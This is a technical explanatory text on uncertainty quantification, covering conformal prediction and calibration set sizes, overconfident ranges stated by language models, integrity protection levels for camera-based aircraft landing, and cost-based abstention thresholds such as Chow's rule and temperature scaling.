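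A large calibration set also keeps intervals from being needlessly wide. According to *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025), if no two calibration errors are equal, coverage exceeds its target by at most 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 999 cases, the excess is at most 0.1 percentage points.

### When the calibration set is too small

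In the example, raising the coverage from 90% to 95% moves the rank from 18 to 19. The 19th error is 6.5 metres, so the interval grows to 33.5 to 46.5 metres and now includes distances at which the car can't stop. For 99% coverage the rank is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, which rounds up to 20. There is no 20th error, so by convention the method uses infinity, and the interval contains every possible distance.

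An interval is finite only if the rank is no larger than the number of calibration cases:

(1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, which gives n ≥ (1 − α) / α

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the same minimum. For 99% coverage, α is 0.01, so n must be at least 0.99 / 0.01 = 99.

| Coverage | Misses allowed | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 9 |
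| 95% | 1 in 20 | 19 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 99.99999% | 1 in 10 million | 9,999,999 |

When the set has the minimum number of cases, the method uses its largest error, so one freak reading or wrong label determines the width of every interval. A stable width requires several times as many cases.

A car camera that takes ten images a second collects ten million images in 278 hours, but consecutive images are nearly identical. If the car met a new situation once a minute, it would need 19 years of non-stop driving to meet ten million. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that regulators often demand very high coverage for high-impact events, while calibration sets tend to be small because the same data can't also be used to train the model. When the calibration set is too small for the required coverage, the interval becomes infinite, which meets the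 requirement but "is of no practical utility".

### Noise, weak models and unfamiliar conditions

More calibration data doesn't narrow the interval if the task itself is noisy. Suppose fog causes errors in distance readings that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Even a perfect model then needs an interval of ±3.3 metres for 90% coverage, ±5.2 metres for 99%, and about ±10.7 metres to miss only once in ten million cases.

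A weak model widens the interval because its own errors add to the noise in the data. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that better language models reached the same coverage with smaller sets of answers.

Plain split conformal prediction also gives every input the same interval width, which *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) calls a major limitation. Suppose 80% of a detector's images are clear, with distance errors spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, and 20% are foggy, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres. To reach 90% coverage overall, the method gives every image an interval of ±5 metres, which contains the true distance for all of the clear images but only half of the foggy ones. An interval of ±1 metre would have been enough to cover every clear image.

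Engineers may widen an interval further in case conditions change. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that the calibration errors have to represent those the system will make in use. If up to 5% of cases in use could be of a kind missing from the calibration set, the interval might miss all of them. To keep 90% coverage overall, it must then cover 0.90 / 0.95 = 94.7% of the familiar cases. That means using the largest of the 19 errors above instead of the second largest, which widens the interval from ±2.0 to ±6.5 metres. If the unfamiliar share could be 10%, the interval would have to cover 100% of the familiar cases, and it would be infinite again.

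### Uncertainty that accumulates along a chain

A distance estimate usually depends on several components. Suppose the obstacle's apparent size, the camera's mounting angle, the slope of the road and the delay in the software each contribute an uncertainty of ±2 metres. An engineer who assumes that all four errors could be at their limit in the same direction adds them up and gets ±8 metres. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, they partly cancel, and the engineer can take the square root of the sum of their squares:

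√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 metres

For an estimate of 40 metres, adding the component uncertainties gives an interval of 32 to 48 metres, while taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 36 to 44. If the stopping distance is 35 metres, only the second interval is usable, because all of it is above 35. The gap between the methods grows with the number of components. With 16 equal components, the plain sum is four times the root of the sum of squares.

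*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares the plain sum with the formula for independent errors on simulated two-stage chains. When the two stages' errors tended to go in the same direction, the true uncertainty lay between the two results. When they tended to go in opposite directions, the paper calls the formula for independent errors too optimistic, but by ordinary statistics it overstates the uncertainty of a sum in that case. The paper recommends reporting both results and using the plain sum for safety-critical chains.

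Misses also accumulate across stages. If each of ten stages produces an interval with 90% coverage, and the stages miss independently, all ten intervals are right only 35% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed 10% of misses equally, so each stage may miss in only 1% of cases. Each stage then needs at least 99 calibration cases, and its interval becomes 57% wider if errors are normally distributed.

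*PASC* (2026) argues that, in multi-stage language systems, dividing the allowed error equally among the stages makes the sets too large at the easy stages. The correction is also too cautious when stages tend to fail on the same inputs. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) attributes this tendency to the stages' shared inputs and internal representations. If all ten stages fail on the same images, 90% coverage at each stage gives 90% coverage for the whole chain without the correction.

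Groß and colleagues describe the same problem for the following vehicle. If several quantities besides friction are uncertain, and engineers give each one a fixed share of the acceptable uncertainty, the system has to use a more pessimistic value for each. The researchers suggest combining the uncertainties first and then choosing one safety margin for the distance. The component that calculates the distance must then combine the uncertainties correctly.

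### Why no method can promise coverage for every individual

The coverage that conformal prediction guarantees, such as 90%, is an average over all inputs. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with 95% coverage. The ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95% coverage overall, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

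Patients would prefer a range with 95% coverage for people exactly like them. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If the inputs vary continuously, as weight and blood values do, a method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. Roughly, this is because no calibration patient has exactly the new patient's values, so without assumptions nobody can rule out that people with those values respond differently from everyone else.

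Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, one that requires the stated coverage only for groups that make up at least a certain share of the population, however the groups are defined. A crude way to achieve this is to make misses so rare that even if they all fell in one such group, it would still have the stated coverage. If the interval may miss for 5% of any group, and the smallest group is 10% of patients, the engineer can allow misses for only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of all patients, so the intervals need 99.5% coverage. For groups as small as 1% of patients, they need 99.95% coverage, which takes at least 1,999 calibration cases.

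Their main theorem shows that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give essentially narrower intervals on average than this crude one. Engineers can still get guarantees for a limited list of groups named in advance by calibrating each group separately, but each group then needs at least 99 cases of its own for 99% coverage, so 20 groups need at least 1,980. If one group makes up 1% of a random sample, engineers have to collect about 9,900 cases to expect 99 from it.

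Calibrating separately for different groups can widen intervals that are too narrow and narrow those that are too wide. In the experiments on AI agents, intervals meant to cover 80% of outcomes covered only 64.6% for the most volatile agents. Calibrating by volatility raised this to 80.4% and widened those agents' intervals.

### Sets of answers from language models

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, applied split conformal prediction to two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and the Arabic-focused Jais-adapted-7B. The models answered 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of its target in all 24 settings. The table shows the average number of answer options in the prediction sets after a temperature correction.

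| Model and language | Accuracy | Options in set, 80% coverage | Options in set, 90% coverage | Options in set, 95% coverage | Sets with every option, 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 46% | 63% | 74% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 63% | 78% | 88% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 72% | 86% | 93% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 77% | 89% | 95% | 67% |

A program that picked options at random would need to include 90% of them to reach 90% coverage. Jais needed 89% in Arabic, so its sets gave the user almost no information. Qwen's English sets were more useful, and 23% of them contained a single option. Only 87% of these single answers were correct, which is possible because the 90% guarantee applies to all sets together. In Qwen's Arabic results, coverage also varied by subject, from 78% for surgery to 96%.

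The results show that conformal prediction can meet its target every time and still produce mostly unusable answers. They come from two small models on exam questions, and the two sets of questions differ in subject and level as well as language, so they don't show that Arabic itself makes the prediction sets larger.

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of options, so researchers usually sample several answers and choose a set from them. *TECP* (2025) sampled ten answers per question, and its average set for a 90% target contained close to nine of them. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) obtained far smaller sets from the model Qwen3-8B but missed the 90% target on three of the four datasets.

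| Dataset | Coverage | Average answers in set |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81% | 1.8 |
| AmbigQA | 67% | 1.3 |
| OpenNQ | 70% | 1.2 |
| AmbigInst | 94% | 1.0 |

A likely reason is that a set made from sampled answers can't contain a correct answer if none of the samples is correct. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) describes this problem. Multiple-choice sets avoid it because they can always include every option.

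### Intervals that language models state themselves

A user can also ask a language model for a range, but nothing guarantees how often such ranges will contain the true value, and they tend to be too narrow.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Models answered each question with a range of powers of ten. On average, ranges with a stated confidence of 99% contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time at a stated 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it were working from only part of the range of plausible answers, without the extremes.

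They then measured how far the true answers fell outside the stated ranges on separate questions, and used conformal prediction to extend both ends of the ranges. Coverage rose to nearly the stated levels. At the 99% level, the average interval score, which penalises both width and misses, fell by more than half. The wider ranges scored better because a miss at that level adds 200 points for every power of ten between the answer and the range.

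FermiEval's main results come from small commercial models. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' stated 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. More reasoning made the ranges wider on average, but not significantly more likely to contain the true value. Conformal prediction brought most results close to 95%, but some calibration groups were very small. Hobor and colleagues flagged groups with fewer than 15 cases, although a 95% guarantee needs at least 19.

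Newer models do better, at least on forecasts. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave eleven models 1,000 questions about future quantities and let them search news articles. The models' 90% confidence ranges contained the outcome 79.1% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, the worst. All the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so they had some information about their own errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were wide and still missed about a third of the outcomes, so a range can be both too wide to act on and overconfident.

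Ranges that are too narrow and conformal sets that are too large can both result from a model having too little information about the question. Without correction, the model's ranges understate its uncertainty. Conformal prediction corrects the coverage by making the sets wide enough to reflect that uncertainty.

### Narrowing an interval

The safest way to narrow an interval is to reduce the errors with a better sensor or model and then recalibrate, because this adds no new assumption. If labelled data are scarce, engineers have to divide them between training and calibration. More training data usually reduces the errors, while more calibration data makes the chosen rank more reliable. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses this trade-off between interval length and coverage error.

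If only one end of the range is dangerous, engineers can use a one-sided interval, which puts all the allowed misses at that end. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres, a two-sided 90% interval extends 3.3 metres towards the car, while a one-sided 90% interval extends 2.6 metres. This assumes that errors in the other direction are harmless, but they could cause needless braking and a rear-end collision.

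Another remedy is to make the width depend on the input. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* trains a model to predict the lower and upper ends of the interval directly, then corrects them using conformal prediction. Average coverage is still guaranteed for exchangeable data, but the intervals will be narrow for easy inputs and wide for hard ones only if the model can tell the two apart. In the fog example, calibrating separately for clear and foggy images would give intervals of ±0.9 and ±9 metres, each with 90% coverage. The car must then be able to recognise fog, because if it treats a foggy image as clear, the ±0.9 metre interval will contain the true distance only 9% of the time.

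In a chain of components, engineers can use the smaller, root-sum-square figure if they assume that the errors are independent. They can avoid that assumption by running the whole chain on labelled cases and calibrating only the final distance. This requires calibration data for the whole chain, and the engineers have to repeat the calibration whenever they change a component.

Removing options also makes sets smaller. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) built sets of candidates for the next token in a text, with a coverage target of 90%. The sets contained the true token 91.2% of the time but averaged 847 tokens. The paper's remedy is to restrict the vocabulary. If the true token lies in the restricted vocabulary with probability p, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 0.9 × p, or 85.5% when p is 95%. For a road detector, the equivalent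 would be to leave rare objects off the list of possible labels, but those objects may matter most.

Very high coverage requires a stronger assumption, because engineers must estimate errors larger than any they have seen. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to fit a curve to the largest calibration errors and extend it beyond the data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a method of this kind whose coverage is correct only under certain assumptions and in the limit of large samples.

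The choice of curve can greatly change the width of the interval. Suppose a detector's error exceeds 2 metres in one case in ten and 4 metres in one case in a hundred. If each further factor of ten in rarity adds 2 metres, the error exceeded once in ten million cases is 14 metres. If each further factor of ten doubles the error instead, that error is 128 metres. Both curves fit the two known points exactly. An interval of ±14 metres might still be usable on a motorway, but one of ±128 metres would not.

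Engineers can also accept lower coverage where a miss does less harm. Groß and colleagues describe a design that adapts the acceptable uncertainty to the situation, since a rear-end collision at very low speed is less severe. Such a system has to judge the situation correctly. They also cite a warning in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, against dividing driving situations so finely that the safety requirements become too low.

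## How do all three failures arise when an aircraft lands by camera?

Researchers at Stanford University and Airbus are developing a system that calculates an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway. The system can report a wrong position with high confidence, reject one image after another during the approach, or give a position range too wide to use for landing. The researchers have adapted methods from satellite navigation to limit these failures.

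Airliners can already land automatically, guided by radio beams from the ground or by satellite signals. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) explains that aircraft and vehicles near the runway can disturb the beams, and that jamming or false signals can disrupt satellite guidance. Landing by camera depends on neither, but the runway has to be visible.

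### From four corners to a position

A neural network first estimates the horizontal and vertical pixel positions of the runway's four corners in the image, with a standard deviation for each coordinate. The system has the corners' actual locations on the ground, so it can search for the aircraft position and orientation from which they would appear closest to where the network placed them. The search gives less weight to corners with larger standard deviations.

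The system then converts uncertainty about the corners into uncertainty about the aircraft's position. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (2024) compares three ways to do this.

The aircraft combines the camera's estimate with those of its other sensors, so the stated uncertainty determines how much influence the camera has. The usual formula weights each estimate by one over the square of its stated standard deviation. Suppose the camera and the other sensors each measure height with a true standard deviation of 10 metres, so they should count equally. If the camera's stated standard deviation is 2 metres, it gets 96% of the weight, and the aircraft follows the camera's errors almost completely. If it is 50 metres, the camera gets 4% and contributes almost nothing.

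### Terms from satellite navigation

The alert limit is the largest position error tolerable for a particular operation. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on satellite navigation, gives limits of 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally for LPV-200, a type of satellite-guided landing approach. The horizontal limit en route, where there is far more room, is 2 to 4 nautical miles in a table from the European Space Agency (ESA).

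During the flight, the system calculates a protection level, which is a bound on the position error. The probability that the true error exceeds this bound without an alert must be very small, at most 2 in 10 million per approach for LPV-200. ESA's *Aircraft integrity* (2020) describes the protection level as a circle around the aircraft that contains all the places it might be, and the alert limit as a wider circle around that. If the inner circle grows to the size of the outer one, the system has to warn the crew.

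Hazardous misleading information occurs when the true error exceeds the alert limit and the system gives no timely alert. For LPV-200, the alert must come within six seconds.

Continuity is the probability that a system working at the start of an operation keeps working until the end. The international standard for LPV-200 allows a loss of service, from all causes combined, in at most 8 of every million 15-second periods.

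| Failure | Term in satellite navigation | How it happens in a camera landing |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error | Hazardous misleading information | The position is wrong by more than the alert limit, but the system accepts it |
| Repeated uncertainty | Loss of continuity | The system rejects images for so long that it interrupts the approach |
| Overly wide interval | Loss of availability | The protection level is larger than the alert limit |

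Unlike most of the intervals in the previous section, a protection level has to hold even if one of the measurements is badly wrong and the system has not detected the error.

### Checking whether the corners agree

Satellite receivers look for faulty measurements by checking whether the measurements agree with each other, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). *Advanced RAIM* illustrates it with two measurements of the same position, each with a standard deviation of 1. One is 0 and the other is 10. Their difference is about seven times its own standard deviation, which noise can hardly explain, so at least one measurement is probably faulty. But if both were wrong by 10 in the same direction, they would agree perfectly and the check would not detect the fault.

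*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to runway corners. Four corners provide eight pixel coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, three for each, which leaves two spare numbers for a check. The system calculates where the corners should appear from its estimated position and orientation, then compares this with where the network placed them. The differences are called residuals.

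If the network misplaces one corner, usually no position fits all four, so the residuals are large. The system divides each residual by its stated standard deviation, adds the squares and takes the square root. It rejects the image if the result exceeds a threshold τ.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operators will tolerate. If the errors follow a bell curve with the stated standard deviations, the chance of rejecting an image without a fault is

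e<sup>−τ²/2</sup>

This short form applies only when there are exactly two spare numbers. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, allow one false alarm in 100,000, which gives a threshold of 4.8. Allowing one in 1,000 would lower the threshold to 3.7, so the check would catch smaller faults.

Even a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 may be too high if it applies to every image. The networks in the 2025 experiment processed at least 30 images a second on a laptop, or 450 in 15 seconds. The chance of at least one false alarm in that time could be as high as 0.45%, more than 500 times the chance of losing service that the LPV-200 standard allows. A single rejected image need not interrupt the approach, because the other sensors can guide the aircraft for a thirtieth of a second. But false alarms may come in runs, like the uncertain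 images of the car's detector, so engineers have to decide how long a run the aircraft can tolerate.

### The 2025 experiment

Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 images from LARD, a public collection of runway images, and used another 1,261 for validation. They cropped every image around the runway, so the experiment did not test whether a system can find the runway. The networks' average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels.

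The researchers examined the uncertainty of one of these networks more closely and found that its predicted standard deviation was typically about one pixel. The network was well calibrated but slightly overconfident. For safety-critical use, they suggest widening each standard deviation by about 20%, which would make the network fully calibrated on the validation images.

They then tested the residual check on a mistake the network had made in one image, where it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. To simulate this mistake in all the validation images, they kept the network's outputs and moved the stored position of the far end 184 metres back. The residuals were clearly larger than in the normal images, so the check could reliably detect the fault.

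This is good evidence that the check can catch a gross error of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the check can catch smaller errors or other kinds of fault, because the researchers simulated one displacement of a fixed size. They also say that further studies on real-world images are necessary.

### Does a larger stated uncertainty make the check more sensitive?

Valentin and colleagues contradict themselves about how overly large stated uncertainties affect the check. They first explain that these make the check less sensitive, so more images pass. They then recommend slight underconfidence because it keeps the check more sensitive, even though it causes more false alarms.

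A larger stated uncertainty can let a faulty image pass, because the system divides the residuals by that uncertainty before comparing the result with a threshold. Suppose a faulty corner produces residuals with a combined size of 5.5 pixels. With a stated standard deviation of 1 pixel, the result is 5.5, which exceeds the threshold of 4.8, so the system rejects the image. With 1.2 pixels, the result is about 4.6, and the system accepts it.

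Small errors in the stated uncertainty have a large effect on false alarms, as the table shows for a threshold of 4.8.

| Stated standard deviation | True standard deviation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1.2 pixels | 1 in about 3,000 images |
| 1 pixel | 1 pixel | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1.2 pixels | 1 pixel | 1 in about 16 million |

The top row roughly describes the 2025 network before the suggested correction. The network would raise false alarms more than 30 times as often as intended, but 1,261 images are too few to detect this, because even at the higher rate they would probably produce none.

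Slight underconfidence can still be safer because it widens the bound on the aircraft's position, so the recommendation may be sound despite the flawed reason given for it.

The algorithm printed in the 2025 paper also appears to reverse the decision. It rejects an image when the probability density of its residuals is high, so it would reject the images whose corners agree best. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues reject an image when the residuals are large, which is the rule described above.

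### Why the bound needs assumptions about faults

Some faults leave no trace in the residuals. A fault could move all four corners in the image to where they would appear if the aircraft were 300 metres further from the runway. The corners would still be consistent with one another, so the system would accept a position that is wrong by 300 metres. The error could also be 3,000 metres. Unless engineers make assumptions about which faults can occur, no finite bound is large enough, so the protection level is infinite.

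Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check gets worse as the errors of the corners become more correlated, and that it can't detect the fault at all if the errors are perfectly correlated. Satellite navigation has the same weakness. According to *Advanced RAIM*, faults have twice affected several satellites at once in GLONASS, the Russian system. In the worst case, such faults produce measurements that are wrong but consistent with each other. A receiver can compare satellites from different systems, but the four corners all come from one network and one image.

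Beyer Bruvik and colleagues therefore assume that only a limited number of corners can be faulty at once. To detect a fault, the system must be able to determine the position and orientation from the good corners alone. This takes at least three good corners, because there are six unknowns and each corner provides two coordinates. With only two good corners, many positions would fit. So with four corners, the system can guard against one faulty corner but not against every combination of two.

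The check also can't identify which corner is wrong. If the system removes any one of the four, it can fit the remaining three almost perfectly, whether or not the faulty corner is among them, so it has to discard the whole image.

Klushyn and colleagues describe a different safeguard, which removes corners with a high stated uncertainty before the system calculates the position. In their tests, this improved the calibration of the remaining corners. But if the system starts with four corners and removes one, it has no spare coordinates left for the residual check, so it can no longer detect a confident error in the other three.

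### How likely is a faulty corner?

The protection level also depends on how often corners are faulty. For satellites, engineers can base this rate on years of service records, monitoring and the operators' published commitments. Nobody has comparable records for neural networks that locate runway corners. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner is faulty in one image in 10,000, independently of the others.

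Under this assumption, two or more corners are faulty in only about 6 images in 100 million, which is small compared with the total risk of 1 in 100,000 that the researchers allow. But the 184-metre error moved both far corners at once. If a network misidentified the far end of the runway in one image in 10,000, this fault alone would occur ten times as often as the total risk allows. The residual check detected the simulated version of this fault, but with four corners the protection level does not cover two-corner faults in general.

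The assumed rate matters even if the faults are independent. If each corner were faulty in more than about 1.3 images in 1,000, double faults alone would use up the entire allowance, and the method could not give a finite bound with four corners.

Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. The 1,261 validation images contain 5,044 corners. Even if all the corners were independent and free of faults, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, six times the assumed value.

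### A fault term plus a noise term

The protection level in each direction, such as height or distance along the runway, is the sum of two terms:

protection level = g × λ + k × σ

The noise term, k × σ, covers ordinary errors when no corner is faulty. Here σ is the standard deviation of the calculated position in that direction, and k depends on the allowed risk. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assign half of their total risk of 1 in 100,000 to noise, which makes k about 4.6, compared with about 2 for an ordinary 95% interval.

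The fault term, g × λ, covers a faulty corner that the check has missed. Here λ is the size of the largest fault that the check could miss too often, measured by its effect on the residuals. One of the four corners is faulty in about one image in 2,500, and the other half of the total risk allows the check to miss 1.25% of those faults. The check would miss a fault at the threshold of 4.8 about half the time, so λ must be larger, about 7.

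The slope g converts this into a position error. It is the number of metres a fault moves the calculated position for each unit it adds to the residuals. The system calculates g for each corner, using the direction of error that makes g largest, and takes the largest value among the corners.

Raising the accepted false alarm rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 would shrink the fault term by only about 16%. The noise term would stay the same.

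Both terms are proportional to the predicted uncertainty of the corners, so if the network's standard deviations are 20% too large, the protection level is 20% too wide. Standard deviations that are too small make it too narrow, and the true error can then exceed it more often than intended.

### A range of hundreds of metres

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with a standard deviation of one pixel in each corner coordinate. The protection level along the runway was more than 400 metres when the aircraft was 1 kilometre from the start of the runway, and more than 700 metres at 2 kilometres. The sideways and vertical protection levels were 24 to 52 metres.

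The system is poor at measuring distance because the camera looks at the runway almost head-on. When the aircraft moves forward, the runway's corners shift in the image in nearly the same way as when it tilts its nose, so the system can hardly distinguish the two. The error matters for the descent because, on a 3-degree approach path, an aircraft that is 400 metres closer to the runway should be 21 metres lower.

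If the LPV-200 limits applied, the system would be unavailable at both distances, even with a perfectly calibrated network and no faulty corners. The case study allows a risk of 1 in 100,000, while LPV-200 allows only 2 in 10 million. With the stricter requirement, the same formula gives protection levels almost a fifth wider, so the system would exceed the limits by even more.

One remedy is to take the aircraft's orientation from another sensor, so that the camera only has to determine the position. At 2 kilometres, this reduced the protection level to less than 140 metres along the runway, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically. The last two figures are well within the LPV-200 limits, but the distance along the runway is still too uncertain. With only three unknowns, four corners would also be enough to guard against faults in two of them. However, the calculation treats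 the orientation as exact, so it doesn't cover faults in the orientation sensor.

The other remedy is to locate more points, for example along the edges of the runway. At 1 kilometre, 20 points reduced the protection level along the runway from more than 400 metres to about 32 metres, and 30 points to less than 26 metres. With five or more points, the system can also guard against two faulty ones. These results assume that each point fails independently, but if the network mistakes a taxiway for the edge of the runway, it may misplace every point on that edge.

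Conformal prediction could also provide bounds, and *LARD 2.0* (2026) cites work that applies it to runway detection. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues point out that existing conformal methods do not account for specific faults or connect the bound to an alert limit.

### Fog and long distances

The network's uncertainty can be well calibrated in the image while the uncertainty of the calculated position is not. Klushyn and colleagues found this with a runway network trained on a large internal collection of landing images. They attribute it to the position calculation, which assumes that position errors are proportional to small pixel errors and that the camera's settings and mounting are exactly known. The first assumption becomes inaccurate when the runway is far away and covers few pixels. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues also make this assumption, so their protection levels could be too small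 at long range.

Fog caused a more serious problem. Images from a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport differed from the training data. The network failed on several of them, and its stated uncertainty did not consistently increase. An aircraft that combined these estimates with estimates from its other sensors would give the camera too much weight.

The residual check might detect some of these failures because it tests whether the corners fit together instead of relying on the network's confidence alone. Klushyn and colleagues recommend additional safeguards, such as integrity checks in the navigation system. But if the fog persists, a working check may reject one image after another. An airliner flying at 70 metres a second covers the last 2 kilometres before the runway in less than 30 seconds, so the crew would have little time to switch to another landing aid or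 abandon the approach.

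## Can one failure be reduced without making another worse?

Engineers can easily reduce a system's confident errors by making it abstain more often. To reduce both confident errors and abstentions, they have to make the system more accurate or better at distinguishing its right outputs from its wrong ones. Several methods do this to some extent, but the improvement often shrinks when conditions change.

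### When answering is worth the risk

Whether a system should answer depends on what errors and abstentions cost. In 1957, C. K. Chow studied this choice for machines that recognise printed characters. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs E and an abstention costs A. If an output has probability p of being correct, answering costs (1 − p) × E on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than abstaining when

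(1 − p) × E < A, which means p > 1 − A / E

Under Chow's rule, if an error is 100 times as bad as an abstention, the system should answer only when p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 0.99. If an error is only five times as bad, perhaps because abstaining makes the car brake hard in traffic, the threshold drops to 0.80.

The exam scoring described earlier, with a penalty for wrong answers, follows the same rule. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, an abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer, and an error scores 1 + λ points less. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore λ / (1 + λ). *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the threshold for language models.

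Chow's rule reliably gives good decisions only if the stated confidence is accurate. Suppose outputs with a stated confidence of just over 0.99 are correct only 95% of the time. If an error has a loss of 100 and abstaining has a loss of 1, the system answers, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, when it should have abstained. If abstaining has a loss of 20 instead, the same overconfidence does no harm, because the expected loss from answering is still lower.

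The penalty for abstaining can also change from one image to the next. The car's detector does almost no harm by abstaining on the first image, but abstaining on a fifteenth in a row may force an emergency stop. If the penalty for abstaining rises from 1 to 20 during the run and the penalty for an error stays the same, the threshold should fall from 0.99 to 0.80. A fixed threshold can therefore prolong repeated uncertainty.

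### Moving a threshold and improving separation

The next table compares two hypothetical detectors that each process 1,000 images and classify 950 correctly. Both are well calibrated, but the second is better at assigning low confidence to its wrong outputs. Each error carries a penalty of 100.

| Detector and threshold | Wrong outputs given | Outputs withheld | Total cost if an abstention costs 1 | Total cost if an abstention costs 20 |
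|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 0.99 | 5 | 300 | 800 | 6,500 |
| First, 0.80 | 20 | 100 | 2,100 | 4,000 |
| Second, 0.99 | 3 | 150 | 450 | 3,300 |
| Second, 0.80 | 12 | 80 | 1,280 | 2,800 |

Lowering the first detector's threshold from 0.99 to 0.80 reduces abstentions by 200 but lets through 15 more errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful an error is compared with an abstention. Replacing the first detector with the second reduces both errors and abstentions at either threshold, so it is an improvement regardless of their relative harm. Similarly, an uncertainty interval can be narrowed either by accepting that it will miss the true value more often or by improving the sensor or model.

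In object detection, discarding a doubtful output can be dangerous. If the software deletes a low-confidence detection of a pedestrian and passes nothing on to the planner, abstaining has the same effect as missing the pedestrian. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how many correct detections a threshold may remove before it does more harm than good. For example, if a detector makes 900 correct detections and 100 false ones and misses 100 objects, a threshold that removes half of the false detections may remove at most about 41 correct ones. Removing more lowers the detector's F1 score, which counts false and missed detections equally.

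The harm from each error is hard to quantify, so Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues let the engineer limit one of them instead, for example by allowing the threshold to remove at most 5% of correct detections. The software then finds the threshold that removes the most false detections within that limit. It also searches for the best weighted combination of the uncertainties about an object's class and position. Changing the limit only trades one error for the other, but a better combination can separate correct detections from false ones more accurately. On three driving datasets, the whole method raised the rate of recognised failures by 36–60% compared with conventional approaches.

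### Why recalibration alone leaves the errors in place

Many corrections apply one increasing function to every confidence value. This keeps the outputs in the same order, so the most confident ones still contain the same errors, as with the recalibrated detector described earlier.

Recalibration can still prevent bad decisions. In the example above, it would change the stated 0.99 to 0.95, and the system would then withhold those outputs under Chow's rule. But the engineer could get the same result by raising the threshold on the original values. Recalibration helps engineers put the threshold in the right place, but it doesn't make the system better at distinguishing its errors from its correct outputs.

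Some corrections to confidence values make the ranking of outputs worse. Histogram binning replaces all the confidence values in a bin with one number. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against using it for abstention because the system can then only choose at random which outputs in a bin to withhold.

### Temperature scaling

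Temperature scaling is the most common correction for neural networks. The engineer runs the trained network on labelled images it hasn't seen, then divides its raw scores by a constant T, chosen to give the lowest log loss on those images. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The method needs no retraining and adds almost no computing time.

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores, and the correction divides that gap by T. With T = 2, a gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.88 instead of 0.98, and a gap of 2 gives 0.73 instead of 0.88. The larger gap always gets the higher confidence, so the correction can't change how predictions rank by confidence.

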